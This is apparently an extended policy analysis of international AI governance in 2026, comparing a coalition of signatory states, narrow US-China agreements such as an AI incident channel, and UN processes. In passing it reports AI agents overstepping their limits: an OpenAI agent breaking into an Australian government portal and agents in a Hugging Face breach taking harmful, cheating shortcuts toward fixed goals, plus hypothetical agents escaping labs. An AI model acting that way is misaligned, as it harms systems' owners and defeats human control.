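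Only five states, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, appear both among the Call's first signatories and on the Paris list of 10 November. Germany, Australia and Singapore had signed the Call but were not on that list, and neither was the European Commission, which enforces the only major law on general-purpose models among these governments. The coalition therefore has many signatories but a small core. Its members are trying to connect their initiatives. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed on 12 November, the two governments agreed to look for ways their initiatives could support cooperation in international forums, and to share testing practice between AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway. The statement is not legally binding.

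The G20 includes the United States, China and India, and it works by consensus, so any one of them could block a joint text. Burnham could seek wording that the United States and China would accept, but it would probably be vaguer than the Call. He could also offer a stronger text for willing members to sign alongside the summit, in which case the Manchester Compact would be another coalition document.

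### Who should lead?

Carney has proposed a permanent body for "technology stability" that would help set norms and constraints on AI, Zeff and colleagues reported. The name echoes the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board coordinates financial regulators but has no power to bind them. Canada has also proposed an AI safety organisation within the G7. That group would be narrower but stronger, since the G7 includes the United States. It would leave out Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, whose signatures make it harder to dismiss the Call as a Western project.

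In June 2026, the heads of leading laboratories called for an American-led coalition. By mid-July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the US government's role.

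An American-led club would consist of producers, whereas the signatories of the Call are mostly customers. Its one large advantage is that the American government has legal authority over the companies that matter most and can convene them. On 29 September President Trump published a set of voluntary safety commitments signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Six weeks later, only OpenAI and Anthropic of the six signed in Paris. But the club would depend on an administration that opposes new structures of global governance, and the other members would have little recourse if a later president lost interest.

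### How a club attracts members

Most international agreements on a shared danger suffer from free-riding. A country that restrains itself bears the full burden, while all countries benefit, including those that did nothing. William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) proposes a remedy for free-riding in climate agreements. Members would adopt a minimum carbon price and penalize non-members with a uniform tariff on all imports from them.

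Suppose a country sells $200 billion of goods a year to club members, who charge outsiders a 3% tariff. Staying out costs it up to $6 billion a year, and it gains by joining if following the club's rules would cost it less than staying out. The penalty grows with the club. If two more of its customers join and its exports to members rise to $300 billion, the same tariff costs it up to $9 billion. A club that reaches a certain size can therefore keep growing, while a very small one may never attract new members.

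Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 world regions. Without a penalty on non-members, no large coalition survived. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, tariffs of a few per cent were enough to bring in most regions. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff did not bring in everyone, because complying cost some regions more than the tariff did. For AI, this suggests that a club could persuade outsiders to accept tests and incident reports, which cost little compared with the revenue at stake, but would find it much harder to persuade them to stop developing a profitable model.

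*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organisation for AI that would certify whole jurisdictions, meaning states and their regulatory systems, instead of individual companies or models.

1. The organisation sets minimum standards for how a state should regulate civilian AI.
2. It examines whether a state has suitable laws and enforces them, and certifies those that pass.
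3. Participating states ban imports of products that contain AI, or were made with it, from uncertified jurisdictions.
4. They may also refuse to sell such jurisdictions the inputs for advanced AI, such as specialised chips.

Trager and colleagues use civil aviation as one of their models for governing AI. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states oversee their airlines, and the United States can stop airlines from a country with poor oversight from opening new routes to American airports. Under a similar scheme for AI, a government would keep control of its own companies, and foreign inspectors would not need to enter laboratories. States that distrust each other might accept this more readily than direct inspection. But the international body would certify only a government's supervision, so it could miss a violation that the government had missed or chosen to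 hide.

The import ban would also be hard to apply. A customs officer can identify an aircraft, but can't reliably tell whether an uncertified model wrote half the code in accounting software. A workable first version would probably cover only uncertified models and the services that openly run on them.

### What members could offer or withhold

The coalition's main asset is access to its customers. The EU alone has about 450 million relatively rich consumers, and companies that spend heavily on training models need to sell them widely. But members also depend on the models they would be shutting out. A country that refuses steel from one supplier can buy it from another, but one that shut out every American model would deprive its own hospitals and businesses of many of the best systems available. Members would bear part of the harm themselves, and the companies know it. A ban on one developer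 that refuses testing is a more credible threat than a ban on a whole country, because customers can move to a competitor that complies.

Members also control parts of the chip supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. German companies make the machines' mirrors and lasers, and Japanese companies supply essential chemicals and equipment. In theory, this gives the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, all signatories of the Call or the Paris Call, great power over everyone's compute. It is hard to imagine them using it against the United States. The machines contain American components, which gives Washington a say over their export, and existing machines would keep producing chips for some time. The Dutch and Japanese governments already restrict such exports to China, so they have less left to withhold. They could offer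 to relax the controls in return for China's participation, but the United States would almost certainly object.

Talent gives the coalition less leverage than its supporters tend to hope. Britain, Canada and France train many leading researchers, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but a democratic government can't stop its citizens from taking jobs in California. It can still fund public research and make it easier for foreign scientists to move there.

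Some benefits would be easy for members to provide. They could recognise each other's test results. Governments could buy only tested models for their own departments, which would need no new trade barrier. AISI's offer of expertise to other countries could also be limited to members, though Burnham has not proposed this. Early warnings about incidents would be a poor members-only benefit. If a coalition knew that rogue agents were attacking hospitals in a non-member country, keeping quiet would be both wrong and reckless, since the agents could reach members' hospitals next.

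### The EU AI Act as a test of market leverage

Europe has already tried to govern foreign developers through its market. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must test their models, notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by fining a provider or requiring it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Four months is too short to learn much from enforcement, since the Commission has to request evidence and hear the company before it imposes a fine.

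Companies' behavior before then is more informative. By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral had all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the law. Google accepted the detailed European code but did not sign the much vaguer Paris Call. It may have had its own reasons for that, but the contrast fits what club theory would predict, because signing the code made it easier to comply with a law that carries fines, while signing the Paris Call brought no benefit.

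Rules set for one market can also spread beyond it. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, uses the term "Brussels effect" for cases where a company follows a strict European rule everywhere because that is cheaper than running two versions of its business. Testing rules could well spread this way, since a developer that has tested a model for Europe has also tested it for Brazil. Rules on release are less likely to, because a company can easily sell a model in one place and not in another. In 2024 Meta withheld new image-processing models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, while development continued elsewhere.

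A more serious gap is that the Act's duties depend mainly on a company placing its model on the European market. A laboratory that keeps a model for its own research may have no obligations to the Commission, even if the model is more dangerous than anything on sale. Market access gives a coalition influence over products, but some of the gravest risks now arise earlier, during development.

### Can a coalition work without the United States and China?

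The most common objection to the coalition is that it would govern few of the leading models. Its governments have direct authority over Mistral, Cohere and Google DeepMind's British operations, but not over the headquarters of any of the largest American or Chinese developers. On this view, the Call and the Paris Call are agreements among parties with little control over what they aim to govern.

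Supporters have a fairly good answer to doubts about American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed in Paris even though their government did not, and the European code shows that American developers will accept detailed rules to keep customers. Washington is not entirely absent, since Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, joined the Paris discussions, according to Stanciuc. If a serious accident changed American opinion, a coalition with working rules could give Congress a tested model.

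The answer depends on the American government letting the companies comply. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. Such tariffs would reverse Nordhaus's mechanism, with the largest outsider penalising the members. A small country might give way quickly, but the EU could hold out for longer, which is one reason the Commission's absence from the Paris list matters.

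A coalition would find it harder to influence China through fines and bans. Chinese developers publish many of their best models as free downloads. A fine based on turnover is a weak threat to a company that earns little in Europe, and a ban on its service would not remove the copies people have already downloaded. The coalition would have to persuade the Chinese government itself. China does not oppose international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), whereas the United States sees no need for global controls. China might therefore respond better to the Call's proposal for an institution built by UN members than to a coalition whose rules it had no part in writing.

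## The case for narrow agreements between the United States and China

A coalition can put pressure on American and Chinese developers only indirectly, through customers and suppliers. Supporters of narrow agreements would instead deal directly with the two governments that have authority over nearly all the leading developers. Even an agreement between Washington and Beijing only to warn each other when a model goes badly wrong would cover most of the models that could cause an international crisis, which a much stronger declaration by fifty other countries would not do. The agreements would have to be narrow because the two governments disagree about many other issues, including chips, tariffs and Taiwan, but they could agree on one danger that both fear without first settling those disputes.

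Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, is the most prominent American official behind narrow agreements. In September he said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The same week, Xi Jinping told President Trump that they could continue a dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Researchers at American and Chinese institutes have proposed topics and procedures for such agreements. Not all of these supporters think narrow agreements are enough. China also wants a world body for AI, while Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead.

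Among company heads, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has set out the fullest plan. He put three proposals to the UN Security Council on 23 September, according to a Xinhua summary. The first was for narrow agreements that all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The second was for systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. The third was for global standards for testing models, with a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Although Amodei wants every country to join the narrow agreements, his proposal still supports the case for starting with the United States and China, because a ban would achieve little without them.

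The biological example is easy to agree on partly because it would require little of either country. Both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which already prohibits developing such weapons by any method. A new ban would add little unless governments also promised to require developers to test for this danger and guard against it. That would be harder for China, because users can remove the safeguards from the open-weight models that its companies publish.

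### What the two governments have agreed

- In May 2024, officials held the first government-to-government talks on AI, in Geneva. Both sides published accounts, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found no major agreement in them.
- In November 2024, Xi and President Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in writing. It is a political statement, and it came with no way of checking compliance.
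- In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a new dialogue on AI, as China's foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first round in September.
- On 25 and 26 September 2026, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a standing AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The commitment appears in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The Chinese list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.
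- On 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The article mentions neither military AI nor the incident channel.
- On 20 November, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

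The incident channel therefore rests on texts from both governments, while the public evidence for the military understanding is one official's account. Bessent also described the understanding in two ways, first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version could restrict air defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles, but the second probably would not. By 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Unless the two governments publish a shared text, it is hard to see how either could accuse the other of breaking the understanding.

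Even the September texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The Americans wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese wrote "in November 2026". The White House also used "super intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI". These differences would matter only if someone later used the terms to decide which incidents the channel covers.

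China's commerce ministry said the September round of AI talks took place, unusually, within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The dialogue therefore involves senior officials who already meet often, but this arrangement also ties AI safety to tariffs. At the September summit the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and they were due to discuss the truce's future in Miami in mid-December.

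### How an incident channel would work

As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said only that each side should be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models.

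*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, presents the most detailed public design. It proposes a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures, and review incidents. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, covering military and civilian systems.

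Such a body would have to settle cases like this one. Suppose the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government portal in June 2026 had instead entered the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese security staff would see an intrusion from American computers and could easily mistake it for an attack by the US government.

The two governments would first need a trigger for warning each other that officials could recognise within hours. It could be unauthorised access by a model to important systems in the other country, or a developer's loss of control over a model that can still reach the internet. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a trigger of this kind in 1971, when they promised immediate notice of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a nuclear war. They were to give notice without waiting for an investigation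 into who was at fault. For AI, the threshold also has to be high enough to exclude the routine hacking that both countries face every day.

The message should go to an office staffed at all hours by people who understand the technical content and can wake a senior official, rather than to a public mailbox like the one OpenAI used to warn Australia. In the example, the American message would identify the developer, the model, the time the intrusion began, the network addresses involved and the task the agent was pursuing. It would also explain how to block the agent and whether the developer had shut it down. It could leave out the model's weights and training method.

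China could check the addresses against its own records and cut off the traffic. The United States would be less likely to face retaliation for something it had not ordered. The channel does not require much trust because the receiver can test the most urgent parts of the message for itself. The underlying risk, according to a paper from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is that a rival could easily misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as deliberate escalation.

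A government could still abuse the channel by passing off a deliberate attack as an accident. The receiver would have to treat each message as a lead to investigate, and would have good reason to doubt it if the traffic continued after the sender had reported a shutdown. A more ordinary problem is that a government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. The channel will be slow unless each government also makes its own companies report quickly, without delays like OpenAI's twelve weeks in the Australian case.

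### What made the Cold War agreements usable

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some messages between Washington and Moscow took many hours to transmit, decode and translate. The following June, the two governments signed a memorandum on a direct link, or hotline, which opened in August 1963. Each side wrote in its own language by teleprinter, which avoided the hasty interpretation a phone call would have required. The messages were encrypted with disposable keys that revealed nothing about either country's secret codes, and operators tested the line every hour. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the 1967 war, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to investigate. Moscow might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

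The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with a more frequent danger. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been harassing each other, and some had collided. Naval officers worked out rules that required captains to keep clear, use agreed signals and avoid simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. The two navies sent complaints through naval attachés and met every year to review incidents. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet or where it could sail, so neither navy gave up much that it valued. Serious incidents became less common, and the annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

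The hotline is the closer precedent for an AI incident channel. The naval rules worked partly because a captain could see the other ship and tell whether it was obeying them. The victim of a cyberattack may not know for weeks which country it came from, let alone whether a person or a runaway AI agent directed it. An AI version of the naval agreement, with rules on how agents may behave across borders, would need much better ways to trace those agents.

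Washington and Beijing's own experience is less encouraging. Godek and Elmgren base their design on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides see some value in them. But in 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, US diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In August 2022, China suspended the maritime talks over a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they did not resume until 2024. The Chinese government has been willing to cut off communication as a punishment, and it could do the same with an AI channel.

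### What rivals can share without giving away an advantage

Much safety research also makes models more capable. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers began partly as safety research and helped turn language models into successful commercial products. A government that shares such a method may strengthen its rival.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, considers whether joint work in each area could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. An agreed procedure for reporting and containing a runaway agent, for instance, would reveal little about how to build a more capable agent. A detailed test of whether a model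 can help make a pathogen is riskier to share, because the questions may point to the difficult steps.

Sharing the idea of a safeguard with a rival may be acceptable even when sharing its design is not. In the 1960s, American officials described to the Soviets the idea of electronic locks that stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without a code, because firm Soviet control of Soviet weapons also made Americans safer. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had turned down a Chinese request for help with the same technology because it feared revealing too much about American warheads.

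Most proposals for the current talks are cautious. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, recommends starting with a short list of model risks that both sides can treat as technical problems. It would postpone red lines and restrictions on release until the parties have built some trust, and would keep export controls out of the dialogue. Tsinghua CISS considers misuse by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors the most promising first subject, beginning with cyberattacks and biology. The overlap is encouraging, although it shows agreement among scholars rather than security officials.

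Scholars and scientists from the two countries have also met unofficially for years, which lets them try out ideas without committing their governments. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* describes experts comparing what they mean by "loss of control", discussing how to sort AI risks into tiers, and working through scenarios about non-state actors and inconsistent behaviour by AI systems. They also discussed how to build on the Lima statement. Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brought Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao to Beijing in March 2024, where participants agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. These meetings give officials shared vocabulary and draft ideas, but they can't show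 that either government would accept the result.

### What about everyone else?

A deal between two governments excludes other countries that live with the consequences. During the summer's incidents, a direct line between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia. Other states also worry that the two powers might agree on rules that protect their own lead. Pakistan warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", according to Roytburg.

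This objection is fairly weak for an incident channel. A warning that prevents a clash between the United States and China helps other countries too, and the channel takes nothing away from them. They can also copy a bilateral arrangement. France and Britain set up their own direct lines to Moscow in the 1960s, and several NATO countries later signed naval agreements modelled on the 1972 agreement. The objection becomes much stronger if the two governments move on to limits. An agreement to restrict open-weight models, for example, would affect companies and researchers everywhere, most of whom would have had no say in it.

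### Can it work when neither side has a legal duty?

Neither government has accepted a legal duty to use the channel or attend the dialogue. The September summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). On 24 September, before his talks with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Roytburg. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). His administration had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before that meeting.

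Supporters can reply that a warning system needs little legal force, because a government that sends a warning is usually protecting itself. The hotline lasted because both sides wanted it to work, even though neither could have sued the other over an unanswered message. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability more durable. He may be right, but the channel needs staff and a procedure before anyone can rely on it.

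The same reply does not work for promises of restraint, because if both governments agreed not to train models above some capability threshold, each could gain a large advantage by secretly breaking the promise while the other kept it. Narrow agreements can therefore make competition less dangerous without slowing it down. Some treaty advocates think the speed of development is itself the main danger, and for anyone who holds that view, narrow agreements are at best a first step.

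## The case for a universal process at the United Nations

An agreement between the United States and China would leave out the other 191 members of the United Nations. Supporters of a universal process think rules that affect every country need every country's consent. An AI agent that escaped from a laboratory in California could break into a bank in Barbados, and the Barbadian government would have to deal with the damage despite having had no say in how the developer tested the agent. Supporters also think wide consent makes rules more effective. A government that helped write a rule has more reason to enforce it, and the more countries apply the rule, the fewer places a reckless developer can move to.

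*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI, is the usual source of evidence that most states lack a say. It examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. The first figure means little because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement that only the G7's seven members could join. The second is more informative, but it leaves out the UN's own resolutions on AI and is now two years old. The Call for Control has since attracted signatories from Central Asia, Africa and the Gulf.

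Supporters differ in what they want from the process. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wants every state to be able to engage "on an equal footing", whatever its technological capacity (Newsday). China has warned against AI governance becoming "a game of the club of wealthy nations", and its vice foreign minister condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers" in a Security Council debate in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. He clearly meant American export controls, so for China a fair system would include access to chips.

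Many developing countries also want access to AI and the skills to judge what they are buying. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy focuses on using AI for development and building African expertise. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados argues that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that can't understand and regulate AI systems can't protect its people (Tan Huiting 2026, reporting in Chinese for Xinhua).

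Access and safety can still conflict. With an open-weight model, a poor country can keep its data at home and need not fear that a foreign company will cut off its access. But users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the model. Countries negotiating a universal agreement would have to decide how much of that risk to accept, and the agreement's supporters have not yet settled this among themselves.

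### The scientific panel

In August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must disclose conflicts of interest and elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country (Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution count*). They elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

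Guterres proposed the panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Paraguay and the United States, which had asked for the vote, opposed the appointments, and the other 72 member states did not vote. According to the UN's account of the meeting, Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because the Russian member had links to a state-owned bank.

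Eight of the panel's 40 members come from African countries, whereas Kenya is the only African member of the Network of AI institutes. Nationality is an imperfect guide to members' experience, since some made their careers abroad. Adji Bousso Dieng, the Senegalese member, teaches at Princeton. Even so, the panel has drawn its experts from more regions than any other international body that assesses advanced AI.

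The panel assesses existing research but does not test models or recommend policies, and the Assembly confined it to non-military uses of AI. It published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, about three months after its first meeting. The report estimated that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China 15% and everyone else 10% (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Most governments, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

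Much of the science was already available in the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads. The UN panel adds a mandate from the General Assembly, so a government that distrusts a British-backed report has another source. But the panel depends on donations. Its secretariat thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy, without whose help it could not have done the work. Regular UN funding would make it easier to present the panel as belonging to everyone.

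The panel can also publish short briefs on urgent events. Its September brief on the Hugging Face breach points out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*). This is probably the best scientific argument for a worldwide reporting system. If agents in ten countries cheated in the same unusual way, each national regulator might dismiss it as a one-off.

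Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticize the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that OpenAI's agents did what the company had built them to do. They say the company gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few limits, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They think the brief presents a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery, and that ordinary liability law is already reason enough to act. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that first proposed the panel, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the UN process.

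The two accounts are more compatible than they sound. The panel itself said that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, and a company can be negligent in releasing agents whose goals it doesn't control. The disagreement still affects policy. If negligence explains the breach, national courts could address much of the problem. But if developers don't know how to train agents reliably, fining one of them won't give the others that knowledge.

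### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue is an annual meeting where governments, companies and civil society discuss AI governance. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, counted delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The EU's diplomatic service put attendance higher, at more than 170 countries and 4,200 people (EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*).

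By either count, far more countries took part than at any AI summit outside the UN. Guterres said 111 of the countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. He presumably meant discussions outside the UN, because the whole General Assembly had adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024.

The meeting produced a non-binding summary by the co-chairs. It records wide agreement on closing the gap in access to AI, building capacity, and protecting human rights and children. Governments could probably have agreed on all of this without the Geneva meeting. The South Centre, a research organisation set up by developing countries, told the meeting that existing commitments now needed money and measurable progress (South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026)).

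### The Security Council

France used its presidency of the Security Council to call the meeting of 23 September 2026 on frontier AI. The Council deals with threats to international peace, and France argued that AI qualifies because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain (Center on International Cooperation). Bengio said that no country alone could contain catastrophic misuse, concentration of power or loss of control. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been the victim in July, suggested requiring developers to share the full records of what their agents did. He also wanted wider use of open-source AI, to avoid concentrating power in a few companies and countries (Xinhua).

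The meeting was a briefing, so it produced no decision. But the Security Council is the only UN body whose decisions can bind every member state without each ratifying a treaty. In April 2004 it required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. It adopted that resolution about seven months after President George W. Bush called for one. The Council could in principle require every state to make its AI developers report serious incidents.

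The Security Council is the UN's fastest route to binding rules on AI, but the United States and China can each veto any resolution, and the White House rejected global governance of AI at the same meeting. The Council is also the least inclusive route, with only 15 members. In 2004, several developing countries complained that it was making laws for states that had no vote on them, and supporters of a universal process make the same complaint about AI.

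### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, with more than 250 participants. At its close, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He wanted it to cover common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards; basic transparency; independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models; and support so that every country could apply them (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). He urged states to finish within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

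The framework resembles the Call for Control in content but puts more emphasis on helping poorer states. Guterres left open whether it should be legally binding. He can't open negotiations himself, and he leaves office at the end of December, so the General Assembly would have to agree on a mandate and his successor would have to make the framework a priority.

Mottley's demands were more concrete. She agreed that a laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency. She wanted this to be a condition of sale. A contract could let a government suspend a service that its hospitals or ministries use, but it would do little against an agent attacking from abroad or a model that people had already downloaded. In those cases Barbados would need help from the country where the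 agent was running, and that is a stronger reason for an international agreement than the kill switch.

French President Emmanuel Macron promoted the Paris Call in a video message, in which he said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. He proposed making its principles a condition of access to markets. That could be effective, but a small country might see it as another rule that others had written for it.

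The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action asks governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of processors to give every country a basic amount of compute, but neither proposal included a sum of money.

### China's world AI organisation

China has meanwhile begun to set up a new body outside the UN. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters there. The agreement describes an independent, intergovernmental body guided by the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). Its stated aims, to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI development "beneficial,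 safe and equitable", are broad enough to suit anything from a training centre to a standards body.

Guterres attended the ceremony, but the organisation is not a UN agency. Signing differs from joining, which normally requires ratification. The 29 initial signatories make up about 15% of the UN's members, so for now the organisation is closer in size to the Call for Control than to a universal body.

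The Shanghai body could still become important to countries that want equipment and training more than rules. China's government presents it as a way to narrow the AI divide and answer the wishes of the Global South. If it offers compute and engineers while the UN offers a call for investment, many governments will work more with it than with the UN in Geneva. They might then adopt Chinese methods for testing models simply because their staff had learned them.

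### What the climate panel did differently

UN officials often compare the AI panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988. The IPCC shows how a scientific body without legal power can influence policy. Its authors assess the published research in long chapters, and outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, and the authors attend to reject changes the science does not support.

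The approval session is slow, but it makes the findings harder to dispute later. A government whose delegates accepted a sentence about sea levels can't easily dismiss it as propaganda at a climate negotiation. The IPCC's first report came out in 1990, the General Assembly opened treaty negotiations that December, and governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992.

Government approval has drawbacks. The IPCC's sixth full assessment took from 2015 to 2023. In 2014, governments removed charts grouping countries' emissions by income from a summary because some feared that others would use the groupings against them in negotiations. Approval also does not guarantee acceptance. In December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference "welcome" an IPCC report whose summary governments had approved two months earlier.

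| Feature | Climate panel | AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of scientists | Governments and observer organisations nominate; an elected bureau selects hundreds of authors | The secretary-general proposes 40 members; the General Assembly appoints them |
| Evidence | Existing research | Existing research |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |
| Final approval | Governments, line by line for the summary | The members, by "broad consensus" |
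| Speed | Six to eight years for recent full assessments | Three months for the preliminary report; annual reports from then on |

The AI panel therefore copied the IPCC's reliance on existing research and its refusal to recommend policies, but not its line-by-line government approval. Leaving out approval was probably the right choice. Developers now release new models every few weeks, so a report that took seven years would describe systems that nobody used any more. Approval would also have given the United States, which voted against the panel's members, a chance to block or weaken every finding.

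The drawback is that no government has accepted the findings as its own. The panel has to earn trust through its methods instead, and so far it has explained them only in outline. When the Assembly appointed the members, Britain urged them to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion. The July report states only that members broadly agree and that no member has to endorse every point, so readers can't tell how many members doubted a particular finding. Publishing a record of the main disagreements would help and would take far less time than an approval session.

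### What institutes could offer countries without one

Few countries will ever have a body like Britain's AISI, and most don't need one, but they do need to know whether the models their citizens already use are safe in local conditions.

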